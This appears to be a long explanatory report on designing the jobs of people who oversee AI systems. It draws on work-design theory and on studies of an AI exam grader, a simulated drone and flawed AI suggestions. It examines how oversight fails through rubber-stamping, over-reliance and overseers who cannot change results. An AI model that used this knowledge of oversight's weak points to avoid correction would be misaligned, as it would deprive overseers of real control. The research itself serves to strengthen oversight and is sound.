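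Adding tasks is the easiest way to improve a dull job, but it doesn't address complaints such as micromanagement. *Work Matters* (Grant, Fried and Juillerat, 2012) describes bank tellers at a large American corporation who found their tasks boring and felt that supervisors micromanaged even their minor decisions. Managers gave them a wider range of tasks to reduce the boredom. Parker calls this job enlargement, and distinguishes it from job enrichment, which gives people more autonomy over planning and carrying out their own work. Giving the tutor a second AI system to check would enlarge her job, while letting her decide which scripts deserve a close reading would enrich it.

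Not everyone wants an enriched job. Hackman and Oldham expected their model to hold more strongly for people with a high need for personal growth. They cited a 1965 study by Turner and Lawrence, which found that workers with more complex jobs were more satisfied in small-town factories but less satisfied in urban workplaces. Some tutors may be content with a job that scores 18, and an employer would have to ask them to find out.

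### From three needs to five characteristics

Self-determination theory describes motivation at work and elsewhere. It holds that people have basic needs for autonomy (initiating their own actions), competence (being effective at something suitably challenging) and relatedness (belonging with other people). It does not cover what a particular workplace, such as an exams office, should change to meet those needs. According to Faas and colleagues, the theory establishes that people have these needs, while the SMART model is more about how characteristics of work can satisfy them.

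In *The SMART model of work design*, Parker and Knight (2024) sort the characteristics of good work into five groups, whose initials spell SMART. The right-hand column below applies them to the tutor.

| Characteristic | What it includes | How the tutor's job could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of tasks and skills, information to process, problems to solve | She compares points with a marking scheme all day |
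| Mastery | Feedback from the job and from others, a clear role | Nobody has told her whether to check every mark or only doubtful ones |
| Autonomous | Control over decisions, timing and methods | The software fixes the order of the scripts and the time for each |
| Relational | Social support, work that matters to others, contact with those it benefits | She never speaks to a student or another tutor |
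| Tolerable | Little overload, role conflict or conflict between work and home | She must clear four hundred scripts by noon and miss nothing |

Parker and Knight link these characteristics to job satisfaction through psychological states. People may see the work as a challenge, find it meaningful, feel connected to others, or experience "activated negative affect", meaning unpleasant, keyed-up moods such as tension. Negative affect fits most naturally with intolerable demands, and feeling connected fits most naturally with relational work.

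Hackman and Oldham's model omits the demands that wear people out, such as workload, and this gap matters for oversight. The job demands-resources model of 2001 includes them, but according to Parker and Knight it has grown to cover more than 30 resources, which makes it hard for a manager to apply. SMART condenses the demands and resources into five groups. It also includes role conflict, such as the hiring manager's. She could score 170 on Hackman and Oldham's 1976 formula and still have targets that she can meet only if she doesn't check closely.

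Demands can become intolerable even when the AI takes work away. *The New Social Image* (2026) describes earlier research on employees who became less satisfied after an AI system took over their simpler, "take-a-breather" tasks, because the remaining work was psychologically heavy. An AI grader that handles every easy answer and refers only the disputed ones would leave the tutor with interesting work but no rest, so a high rating for stimulation can hide a problem with demands.

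The evidence for SMART is stronger for satisfaction than for performance. Parker and Knight checked whether workers' answers to survey questions fell into the five groups, using samples of 1,107 and 709 people. They then followed 573 people over three surveys. Each characteristic at the start predicted job satisfaction at the end, either directly or through the states measured in between. The performance evidence comes from 108 employees, whose scores on particular characteristics correlated with their leaders' ratings. A leader's rating is a poor measure of how many errors an employee catches, especially in oversight, where the leader may not know about the errors either.

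### Testing the argument

Oversight needs both attention and the will to intervene, but the will to intervene is the more general requirement. Alarms can reduce how much a person has to watch, and an auditor who reads logs can stop when she is tired and resume the next day. Neither arrangement works if the person who finds an error would rather leave it alone. The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the power to reject a biased recommendation but little reason to, which shows how easily the will to intervene can be missing.

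The best-supported step is that the design of a job affects people's needs. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, linking autonomy at work with meaningfulness, motivation and satisfaction. It also cites experiments with automated systems. In one, Passalacqua and colleagues trained people for an assembly task, and those who had no part in selecting decisions felt less autonomous and less motivated. For *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge descriptions of workplaces that were identical except for how the employer monitored safety. Respondents expected work to be less satisfying and less meaningful under AI monitoring than under human supervisors, and adding a human to the AI did not remove the difference. However, the study covered imagined jobs and the people being supervised, not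 the people who supervise.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that meeting overseers' needs improves their attention and will. Bainbridge's vigilance evidence counts against the part about attention, since the half-hour limit applies to highly motivated people too. If a job consists of waiting for something that almost never happens, shortening the shift may do more for attention than making the work more meaningful.

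### The drone experiment

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks*, tested the link between autonomy and performance in an experiment they had first described in the 2024 paper. They recruited people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone and analysed data from 274 of them. Each person watched ten forty-second videos. Towards the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as a low battery or rising wind. The participant then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately.

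One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it did not recommend, leaving four, two or one to choose from. In the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, only one action saved the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. In the tenth round, every action ended in a crash.

People with only one selectable action saved more drones and decided faster than everyone else. They also felt less autonomous than every other group and found the task less meaningful than the groups with two or six actions did. On a seven-point scale, they rated their autonomy about 0.45 points lower than the six-action group did after the first round, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 0.88 points lower after the ninth. The gap in meaningfulness grew from about 0.31 to 0.71 points over the same period. Motivation did not differ between the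 groups, but this may mean little because participants did only about ten minutes of actual oversight.

The gain in accuracy is almost no evidence about oversight, because the only button that worked was always the right one. A drone that automatically carried out the AI's choice would have done just as well. If the AI had been wrong, these overseers could not have corrected it, so in Sterz and colleagues' terms they had no causal power over the choice of action. Real systems make mistakes, and people tend to follow them. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports a study in which participants judged whether patients were heading for a medical emergency. Their performance improved by 50% to 60% when the algorithm's predictions were accurate, but degraded by more than 100% when the algorithm was most wrong, even if the data shown alongside did not support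 the prediction.

Among participants who had at least two actions to choose from, each additional point of perceived autonomy went with about five percentage points more correct decisions. The argument about job quality needs a link like this, but this one is only a correlation. Participants learned after every round whether they had saved the drone, and one of the two autonomy questions asked whether they could make decisions about preventing crashes independently. Someone who has just prevented a crash is more likely to say yes, so success may have produced the feeling of autonomy.

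Meaningfulness and motivation did not predict accuracy, but each additional point on either was associated with decisions that were roughly a tenth of a second slower. Participants who cared more may have thought harder, or those who cared less may have wanted to finish quickly.

The groups with two, four and six actions felt about equally autonomous. Faas and colleagues see this as useful for safety-critical work, since a system could rule out bad options without making people feel useless. They also note that an employer could abuse it by offering choices that make people feel in control but change nothing. An overseer in such a job might report high autonomy in staff surveys while her oversight remained nominal, so employers cannot use satisfaction to measure whether oversight is effective.

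### Too little intervention, or too much

Overseers frustrated by their jobs may still try to intervene. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main task had become entering data into an AI system and telling applicants its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to influence the decisions again. Like Bainbridge's night shift, they wanted their work back, but their employer had left them only a hidden way to intervene, and nobody could check whether their interventions helped.

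A more motivated overseer might become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or she might flag more outputs because flagging is the part of the job that feels like a contribution. Only better judgment reliably reduces errors, and surveys of motivation cannot distinguish it from more frequent flagging. To do that, researchers would need to have people oversee a fallible system for months under different job designs, then count both the errors they missed and the correct outputs they overturned.

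More autonomy can also make decisions worse. In an experiment by De Vreede and colleagues, people who could choose whether to see the AI's advice felt more autonomous than people who always saw it, but performed worse. Faas and colleagues suspect that these participants used the mostly accurate advice less often. With a less accurate system, people who had the choice might have performed better than those who always saw the advice.

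A badly designed job can also lead to bad oversight in ways that don't depend on psychological needs. A tutor with four hundred scripts to get through in one morning has about half a minute for each, which is too little time to read a two-page answer, however meaningful she finds the work. Without feedback, she cannot learn which errors she tends to miss, whether or not the lack of feedback bothers her. Bainbridge reported a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. So a badly designed job could make oversight fail even if the argument about needs turned out to be wrong. The remedy would change, though, because smaller batches and reliable feedback should help either way, while measures that only make the tutor feel better about her job depend on the link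 through needs, which is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

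## What experts did and asked for when overseeing an AI grader

Little of that evidence comes from people overseeing an AI that does work they have done themselves. Faas and colleagues collected some in the workshops that led to their design considerations for oversight. People who had graded exams before checked an AI grader's marks, and most started by grading the exams again themselves. They then discussed how it had gone and designed the software they would have liked.

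### Eighty-two answers in twenty minutes

Twelve people took part, in four groups of three. Two groups were computer science students who had tutored a programming course. The other two were psychologists, nearly all of them doctoral students. They knew how to grade but had almost never used AI for it.

Each group met for two two-hour sessions. The first began with the oversight task, for which participants got sample solutions and 41 printed answers to each of two exercises, with the points the AI had awarded underneath. They had 20 minutes to check whether the points were right, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

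For each answer, the researchers gave the grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, the question, the sample solution and the maximum points, and told it to reply only with the points awarded. The psychologists checked real exam answers from anonymous students, while the computer scientists checked answers that o4-mini had written itself, including some it was told to make mediocre.

One of the programming answers shows how little an overseer can do in 15 seconds. The question is about a short function that keeps subtracting 2 from a number until it reaches exactly 5. Starting from 9, it goes to 7, then to 5, and stops. Starting from 8, it skips 5 and runs forever, so it stops only for odd numbers from 5 upwards. The "student" wrote that it stops for every number from 5 upwards and runs forever for every number below 5. The marking scheme gives one point for saying when it stops and one for saying when it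 doesn't, and the AI gave neither. This is defensible, because the answer overlooks the even numbers. But the function does run forever for every number below 5, so a kinder tutor might give the second point. An overseer has to work all of this out before she can say whether the AI made a mistake.

After the 20 minutes, participants wrote on sticky notes what they had been trying to achieve, how they had felt and what they would do differently. Each group then sorted its notes into an affinity diagram, which clusters related thoughts and shows how the clusters connect. In the second session, each person came up with eight ideas in eight minutes, without worrying whether they were practical. Each group chose the ideas it liked and spent 50 minutes building a paper mock-up of an oversight screen.

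Faas and colleagues analysed the workshop videos directly, without transcripts, so that they could take gestures and the layout of the notes into account. They used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers label the moments that seem important, group the labels into themes, and revise the themes until they are coherent. Researchers using this method treat their own interpretation as part of the analysis rather than as a source of error. Two researchers each analysed the workshops they had led, and a third, who had led none, analysed all four.

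### Grading it all again

Participants in every group first set out to check all the answers by grading them and comparing their points with the AI's, but they later decided that this was neither achievable nor efficient. One psychologist complained that "you still had to read everything" and then compare the result with the AI's. Participants described feeling frustrated, stressed and unsupported. Some felt bored or tired, and one group felt useless. Some would have finished the job in their free time.

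The experts gave several reasons why they ended up grading. A psychologist blamed the format of the answers, which looked like any other exam and brought back old habits. Someone in the same group found it hard to concentrate on overseeing a system they knew so little about. A computer scientist felt that somebody had to be responsible for a grade, and that it couldn't be the AI.

The instructions probably contributed too. They first said that the task was to oversee an automated grading system, but then asked participants to imagine being a tutor and told them, "Your job is to grade a test". This gave participants good reason to say they weren't sure whether to grade or to oversee. The instructions also warned them that this kind of work "can be very tiring, frustrating, and hard", and that people had been unable to make AI systems more accurate. Reports of frustration from people who have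 just read this are weaker evidence than unprompted reports. The instructions also said that the professor had set aside only 20 minutes for all the tests, which would make many tutors hurry, although Faas and colleagues describe the task as having no direct time pressure because participants did not have to do it as well as possible.

Better instructions would not have removed the basic problem, which is that a thorough check of a mark is very nearly the same work as giving one. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models this for work in general. A shallow check finds the obvious errors, while a deeper one requires costly steps such as working out the result again independently. If a worker hands a task to an AI, her average cost is

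C_a + C_v + (1 − p) × φ × C_w

where C_a is the cost of using the AI, C_v the cost of checking, p the chance that the AI is right, φ the chance that the check exposes an error if there is one, and C_w the cost of doing the task herself.

Suppose a tutor needs 60 seconds to grade an answer, the AI grades one answer in ten wrongly, and a 15-second skim exposes half of those errors. If she skims every answer and regrades those where she spots an error, she spends an average of 15 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 18 seconds per answer, but one answer in twenty keeps a wrong mark. If she regrades every answer, she spends 60 seconds on each and the AI saves her no time. For 82 answers, skimming takes about 25 minutes and regrading everything takes 82 minutes. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were similar, the participants could not have finished even a skim in time.

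Grading again is a reasonable way to begin, though. A tutor who decides on her own marks before seeing the AI's is less likely to be swayed by a wrong one, and she learns what the system gets wrong. Participants later wanted to concentrate on the AI's weak spots, which they could hardly have known without grading some answers themselves. The mistake was grading all 82, so an exams office could ask tutors to grade a random ten or fifteen first and then decide what else to check.

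### Choosing what to check

In discussion, participants described three other approaches, some they had tried and some they thought of afterwards. The first was to look for points the AI should not have given. They would skim most answers and concentrate on those where they expected the AI to do badly, such as unusual answers and those given no points or full points. The second was to protect students from failing because the AI had been too strict. The third was to finish quickly and enjoy the work by picking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

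Participants felt better about these approaches than about grading everything again, but each approach would let particular errors through. Nobody tested whether the AI did worse on answers it gave no points or full points. A tutor who looks only for students who were failed by mistake will miss those who passed by mistake. The easiest answers to check are probably also the easiest to grade, so the AI may well have graded them correctly. The instructions asked participants to consider how enjoyable each strategy would be, so it is not surprising that they did.

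Two people in the first computer science group differed in which answers they chose to check. One checked the answers with full points because that seemed most efficient, but felt guilty about taking points away, reasoning that without the check the students "would have more points and I screwed them up". The other looked for students whom the AI would wrongly fail, thinking that a few extra points do a student no harm, and had a better experience than the rest of the group. If the two had split the checking of a real exam, a student's mark would have been more likely to go down with the first person and up with the second.

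The happier tutor was not necessarily the better overseer. Marking a student too generously can do harm if the exam is meant to certify competence or if students compete for places. Both tutors wanted to be fair, but they disagreed about which errors were unfair, and nobody had told them which errors the university cared about most.

A few experiences were more positive. The first psychology group was hopeful about saving time, and found the AI's grading very good for one exercise but hard to follow for the other. A member of the second psychology group felt less lonely and more secure in their decisions because they could share responsibility with the AI. But a tutor who feels less responsible for a mark may also check it less carefully.

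### From requests to paper prototypes

Faas and colleagues found that participants wanted four things from an oversight interface: to understand their role, to understand what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with others, including the AI. The prototypes were quite different, as this selection of features shows.

| Group | Features of its prototype |
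|---|---|
| Computer science 1 | Special cases in an area of their own, with a progress bar; confidence scores; the AI's general grading policy; a reminder to finish after a certain time |
| Computer science 2 | Filters; confidence scores and explanations; a finish button but no accept button; a reminder to finish after a certain time; a "Board of Shame" |
| Psychology 1 | Grouped or sorted answers; highlights on the decisive parts of an answer; a penguin that dances or smiles at good answers |
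| Psychology 2 | A menu of exercises or kinds of answer; confidence scores and accuracy figures; a finish button but no accept button; separate steps for finding and fixing errors; reminders to take breaks; a chatbot with a human-like name and appearance |

Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting individual tests and kept only one for finishing the whole task. This is the most interesting idea, because most designers would include an accept button automatically. With an accept button beside every answer, the tutor has to decide on each one, so she reads and grades them all. In Baum and Laux's terms, removing it comes close to turning a gate into a switch, since each mark now stands unless the tutor objects, although she still has to finish the batch as a whole.

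The drawback is that a mark she examined and found correct looks exactly like a mark she never opened. If a student appeals, the university cannot tell from the finish button whether anyone read the answer. The software could record which answers she opened, but this would only show what had been on her screen. The idea also does not suit jobs where a regulation requires a person to confirm each decision. In those jobs, the employer has to keep the confirm button and either find another way to discourage rubber-stamping or give the tutor enough time to grade.

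Some participants wanted to make it harder to correct marks directly, because they had noticed that being able to change the points tempted them to take over the grading. The second psychology group separated finding errors from fixing them, and one group proposed that the tutor give the AI extra instructions and have it evaluate the tests again. Re-evaluation also suits recurring errors. If the AI keeps giving full points to answers that leave out the even numbers, one instruction could correct all of them, and the tutor would see the effect on the results immediately.

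It could also make correct marks wrong, so somebody would have to check the new results. If the AI returns the same wrong mark and the tutor cannot change it, she loses her causal power over that student's result, even though the screen now makes her role clearer. A manual override that takes a few extra clicks would probably keep most of the benefit without this danger.

### Finding the answers worth a look

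All four groups of participants sorted or clustered the answers so that the tutor could concentrate on some of them. The clearest case was students just below the pass mark, whom participants wanted to protect from failing because of an AI error. Checking these students' answers makes sense even if the AI is no less accurate for them, because one wrong point matters more for a student near the pass mark than for one in the middle of the range. For the same reason, a fair design would also show the tutor students just above the pass mark, whom participants mentioned less.

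Three groups also wanted confidence scores, and a member of the fourth would have started with the marks the AI was least sure of, "where they need me most". Such scores are useful only if they are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the marks given with 80% confidence are right. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), which describes a grading system that passes doubtful answers to people, found that uncalibrated models' confidence scores were unreliable. After calibration, the system could grade between 35% and 65% of answers by itself at what the paper calls expert level, and left the rest to human graders. The best calibration setting differed between datasets and needed updating as the data changed.

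Another idea, from a computer science group, was to have the AI assess an answer under several prompts, since differing results might indicate a doubtful mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) examined a similar method, in which answers go to a person if several AI models disagree about them. It worked well for structured questions with a single correct solution. For graded or holistic tasks, sending a person a fixed number of disputed answers was little better than sending the same number chosen at random. If this holds outside physics, the method would help more with the programming exercises than with an open question in psychology, where several models can easily give the same poor mark.

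Participants also asked to see how the AI had reached its decisions. This was partly a response to the set-up, because the researchers had told o4-mini to give points without explanation. If it had explained every mark, participants might have complained about how much they had to read.

### The Board of Shame and the penguin

The second computer science group wanted a place to share funny or creative student answers with other tutors, and called it the "Board of Shame". One member promised to bookmark "every weird edge-case" if the button had that name, and another thought it would be extremely motivating. The board could also help tutors compare how they had judged odd answers, and might reveal a kind of answer that the AI handles badly. A university would want a kinder name and no student names on the board, particularly as some participants included student identifiers in their designs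 so that they could discuss specific answers.

Participants also wanted contact with students, and three groups thought the tutor could add motivational comments, helpful feedback or smileys next to the AI's points. These would give the tutor work she considers worthwhile, but they take time and do not catch errors. Progress bars also had a drawback, because a bar that counts all 82 answers encourages the tutor to grade all of them. Two groups therefore tied theirs to small sub-goals, and the second psychology group drew one and then removed it.

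The two psychology groups proposed the penguin and the chatbot. Participants imagined the AI as a colleague with whom they could discuss a mark and share responsibility. Faas and colleagues warn that this may increase bias and over-reliance. That is plausible, since contradicting a friendly colleague is harder than contradicting a number. Participants may have wanted a colleague partly because the second session's instructions asked for a design that would make checking "easier and more fun". In the later field study with tutors of a statistics course, Faas and colleagues built versions of the filter and the sharing board but left out companion-like features, because those tutors had not asked for them.

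### What the workshops did not measure

Faas and colleagues do not report how many of the AI's marks were wrong or how many errors participants found, so readers cannot calculate hit rates or false-alarm rates. When participants called their first approach inefficient, they were judging their own experience. Those who graded answers again may well have judged each answer they reached more accurately than those who skimmed, but reached fewer answers. The study cannot show whether leaving out the accept button, or any other feature, helps people catch more errors.

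Faas and colleagues acknowledge in the field study that measuring this would also have required a fixed standard for what counts as an error. For example, somebody would have had to decide whether the answer about the function deserved no points or one.

People's requests are also a poor guide to what helps them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) measured errors in three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The existing display listed the steps in detail, but participants using it missed small but consequential errors. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Their self-reports alone would have made the new interface look like a success.

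There are also limits to how far findings from twelve people apply to overseers in general. The participants worked in four groups, so "all groups" means four conversations, and one enthusiastic person can shape a whole prototype. The computer scientists and psychologists had different material as well as different training, so it is hard to say why one group liked filters and another a penguin. The researchers already knew the literature on work design when they looked for themes. Their method allows this, but it means that the match between the themes and the SMART model, on which they built their twelve considerations, is not independent support for the model. In the 2025 version, Faas and colleagues called the result a "generalizable framework". In the abstract of the version for the 2026 Intelligent User Interfaces conference, they say instead that the considerations transfer better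 than the participants' requests do. They still expect the considerations to apply across domains, although all four workshops were about grading.

The workshops are better at revealing problems that a designer might not have thought of than at showing how common those problems are or whether they last. One group is enough to show that an accept button can draw people back into grading, or that a conscientious tutor can feel guilty for correcting a mark downwards. The participants spent 20 minutes on a task that was new to them, and they may have checked too much because they did not know the system yet. A tutor who has seen the AI get three hundred marks right in a row is more likely to check too little, and removing her accept button might then make her check even less.

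## Twelve considerations for designing oversight work

The paper prototypes were all for checking exam marks. To make their advice apply to other kinds of oversight, Faas and colleagues sorted participants' requests under the five headings of the SMART model and wrote twelve design considerations. Each names an aspect of the work for designers to think about, such as how the overseer will learn what her corrections changed. SMART describes whole jobs, but the researchers argue that the software people use at work affects them through the same psychological mechanisms.

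The table applies the twelve to the exam tutor. Most of the helpful choices come from the workshops, and the harmful ones are illustrations.

| Heading | Consideration | A choice that helps | A choice that harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Skill variety | She reads answers, looks for patterns of error and rewrites the AI's instructions | She checks one exercise all day |
| | Meaningfulness | Answers near the pass mark have their own area | Her queue is full of answers that cannot affect anyone's grade |
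| Mastery | Understanding of the AI | She sees the AI's average confidence for each type of exercise | She sees an uncalibrated number beside every mark |
| | Understanding of the role | She has a button for changing a mark but none for accepting it | Her screen looks like a pile of exams |
| | Feedback | She sees how a re-evaluation changed the spread of points | Her corrections vanish without a trace |
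| Autonomous | Timing | She can save an answer for later | The screen moves on after 15 seconds |
| | Method | She can sort and group the answers | The software fixes the order |
| Relational | Peers | She can share an odd answer with other tutors | She sees their verdicts before forming her own |
| | Affected people | She can add a comment to a student's mark | She sees only totals |
| | The AI | She can query a mark in plain language | A chatbot with a name and a face thanks her for agreeing |
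| Tolerable | Role overload | Figures for each exercise show her where to spend her time | All 82 answers appear as a to-do list |
| | Role conflict | She asks the AI to evaluate an answer again | Every mark is an open field that she can overwrite |

### Stimulating

Skill variety is the range of skills the work requires. Designers can easily confuse it with task variety, which Hamouche and colleagues define separately as a range of different activities. Faas and colleagues illustrate skill variety with a screen that offers different exercise types, answer lengths and kinds of student mistake. This would make the tutor's morning less monotonous, but it would vary her material more than her skills, because she would still be comparing answers with a marking scheme. Working out why the AI keeps overlooking the even numbers and writing an instruction to fix it would require another skill. According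 to SMART, such variety helps because people come to see the work as a challenge. It also takes time, since she has to get used to each new activity.

Oversight is meaningful to the tutor if she thinks her contribution is worth making, which is different from enjoying it. A tutor who picks the answers that are most fun to check may enjoy the work without affecting anyone's grade. Faas and colleagues interpret participants' strong wish to contribute as a sign that the task wasn't stimulating enough. That is possible, but people who find a task absorbing also want it to matter, so the wish is weak evidence that the task lacked stimulation.

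### Mastery

Understanding the AI means knowing what it does well and badly. A tutor can understand the explanation of one mark and still not know which of the other 81 to distrust. Faas and colleagues therefore suggest that she could learn more from an average confidence value for each type of exercise than from a value beside every answer.

Even accurate confidence scores have limits. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) points out that they can help people calibrate their trust but do not show why a model might be wrong. Confidence scores can also determine which cases a person sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) accepted the AI's rating if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise had people rate the example.

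What reviewers see can affect their accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analysed 122 items on which an AI had low confidence, of which it had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. When people saw the AI's top two answers, they became much more accurate on the 46 but did not improve meaningfully on the 76, where they adopted a wrong answer from the AI more often than not. An exams office could therefore send a tutor the answers that the AI marked with low confidence, and hide the AI's marks until she has decided on her own.

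Hiding the mark is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a doctor might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task. However, three forcing measures did not reduce the AI's biasing effect in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatry.

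People also tend to find the most effective forcing measures frustrating. The tutor would also have to grade each answer before seeing the AI's mark, and grading is what the workshop participants complained about. Hiding the AI's marks suits a handful of doubtful answers better than all 82.

People who check an AI's work need to know the subject, even if they are familiar with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for choosing a figure. They judged the next seven figures no differently whether the first three were all right or all wrong. A short demonstration of an AI's weaknesses may therefore achieve little.

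Understanding the role means knowing what one is supposed to do. A lack of understanding resembles role conflict, in which the overseer knows what people expect of her but cannot satisfy all of it. Clearer instructions would help a tutor who doesn't know whether to check every mark, but not one whose professor wants every mark checked while the exams office wants the results by noon. Overseers infer their task partly from the controls in front of them, so the interface affects their understanding of the role. According to the SMART account, uncertainty about the role makes people tense.

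Feedback shows the overseer how far she has got and what her interventions have changed, but not whether those changes were right. Faas and colleagues suggest showing how many students passed because of her oversight, or how many of the AI's errors she identified. Counting extra passes would reward leniency, since the count can rise when she wrongly adds points but never when she correctly deducts them. The number of errors found leaves out those she missed. It would be safer to show either figure alongside results from a re-marked sample.

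### Autonomous

Timing autonomy is control over when to do each part of the work. It does not reduce the workload, so a tutor who may check four hundred scripts at any hour before noon still has to check them all. Her "save" function also depends on nothing bad happening while an answer waits, so it would not work for an air traffic controller, who cannot put off dealing with an aircraft.

Method autonomy is control over how to monitor the AI and how to intervene. The tutor might read individual answers, review the AI's general grading policy or look at statistics for the whole exam. In SMART, this control gives people a sense of ownership, which makes the work feel more meaningful. Method autonomy differs from causal power because the tutor could have many ways to sort the answers but still be unable to change a mark.

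Faas and colleagues blur this difference when they compare their framework with the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues. They match one of those conditions, causal power, to the sense of meaning that an overseer gets from identifying with her role. But someone can feel that she contributes without being able to change anything. None of the twelve considerations directly covers whether the overseer can correct a wrong result, so a designer has to check that separately.

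### Relational

A good relationship between peers does not ensure a good second check. Two tutors who mark the same answers independently can catch each other's mistakes without ever meeting. If they discuss odd answers every day, they may enjoy their work more, but their judgments may also grow more alike. Discussing answers after both have marked them gives the tutors company and keeps their first judgments independent.

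The relationship to affected people depends on whether the overseer can recognise and shape her effect on them. This consideration overlaps with meaningfulness, and the area for answers near the pass mark serves both. The two still differ, because a tutor might find it meaningful to improve the AI for future students she will never meet.

The relationship to the AI concerns how the AI's appearance and manner meet the overseer's social needs. What she knows about the AI falls under a separate consideration, understanding the AI. SMART is mainly about relationships between people, but Faas and colleagues extended it because some participants wanted to discuss marks with the AI and share responsibility with it. The relationship to the AI is the only one of the twelve considerations whose wording includes a warning, which is that meeting the need "might affect oversight performance".

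### Tolerable

Role overload means that the job demands more than a person can manage, even if the demands are consistent. Figures for each exercise can help the tutor decide where to spend her time. But an interface can make four hundred scripts look manageable when they are not, for example by showing her only ten at a time.

Role conflict in this framework is mostly the tension between grading and overseeing. Workshop participants tried to reduce it by having the AI re-evaluate answers, or by separating finding errors from fixing them. Beck and colleagues tested a similar separation, in which some participants only had to flag wrong figures while others also had to correct them. Those who also had to make corrections rejected fewer figures, missing more errors but wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was no worse.

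The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject anything. If so, a tutor who can flag a mark without fixing it should catch more wrong marks but also flag more correct ones. That is useful if somebody checks the flags before any marks change.

There is also some evidence against letting overseers overwrite results freely. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a lie-detection model was right 90% of the time, but people who could revise its judgments were right only 76%. But people are bad at detecting lies, whereas tutors know how to grade, so a tutor who grades better than the AI should be able to change its marks.

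### One button under five headings

Removing the accept button is mainly a measure to clarify the overseer's role, but it has effects under every heading.

In terms of mastery, the tutor's role becomes clearer but feedback gets worse. If a wrong mark stands, nobody can tell whether she misjudged the answer or never opened it, and the two problems need different remedies. Her workload becomes more tolerable because disputing ten of 82 marks takes ten entries instead of 82. She may still feel responsible for marks she has not looked at.

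The tutor has more autonomy because she can choose which answers to open, but she can no longer record that an answer is settled. A "seen" tick would let her do that again, though it would probably soon work like an accept button. The work is more stimulating while there are odd answers to find, but it becomes duller once the AI improves and there is little to do but scroll. On the relational side, two tutors who share a batch cannot see which answers the other has examined, so neither can honestly assure a student that a person checked her exam.

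The closest experimental evidence comes from students revising their own writing. For *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 make eight suggestions for each student's data analysis proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed, for example with invented references. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and another could accept the whole batch at once. Everything was accepted by 20 of the 65 students who decided separately and 20 of the 62 who had the batch option. Putting a button beside each item does not make people look at them all, so an exams office may lose less scrutiny than it fears by removing those buttons.

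A third group of 64 students had to write a short reason for each decision. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among students who decided separately without giving reasons. They also accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a hit and rejecting a sound one as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ of about 1.3 with reasons and 0.5 without. Students who gave reasons were better at telling flawed suggestions from sound ones, not just more inclined to reject them. They did better even though many of their reasons were thin, such as "worth adding", and some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion.

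Writing reasons took time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time per suggestion was about 37 seconds with reasons and 15 without. At those speeds, reviewing 82 answers would take 51 minutes instead of 21. Half the suggestions were flawed, so the effort was useful more often than it would be with a good AI grader.

Removing the accept button carries a risk that this experiment did not test, because its participants always had to choose something. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people who wrote with an AI and tended to keep suggestions that did not contradict their views, partly because accepting was easiest. Without an accept button, the tutor accepts a mark by doing nothing. One compromise would be to drop the button for most answers but have her record a verdict and a reason for a small random sample.

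### When the considerations conflict

Faas and colleagues warn that serving one consideration can harm another. For instance, closeness to the people affected can add to overload. If the tutor spends 30 seconds on a comment for each of 41 students, she needs about 20 minutes, which is all the time the workshop participants had. She may also find it harder to lower a generous mark for a student she feels close to. In their later field study, Faas and colleagues add that more contact exposes more of what individual students write to individual tutors. Inviting comments only on answers the tutor opens anyway would limit these problems.

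Letting overseers choose how they work can leave them unsure what their job is. Workshop participants could check the marks however they liked but did not know which decisions were theirs, and Faas and colleagues think this weakened their sense of control. They advise designers to make the limits of the role visible and to offer meaningful choices within them. A university might require a check of every fail, allow the tutor to overrule the AI, and leave the rest to her. She would lose some freedom, but she would have less need to guess what the university wants.

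Feedback can bring back the urge to check everything, as a progress bar that counts all 82 answers would. But unchecked answers still carry risk even if their number is hidden, and somebody has to decide how many checks are enough. The number of unchecked answers could appear on the exams office's screen instead of the tutor's.

The conflict between a friendly AI and independent judgment is harder to assess because little of the evidence concerns oversight. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight combinations of photo, name and writing style. People found the AI most human when all three were human-like, and writing style had the largest effect, but the design accounted for less than 2% of the variation in how human the AI seemed. If this carries over to oversight, a chatbot's writing style would matter more than its photo.

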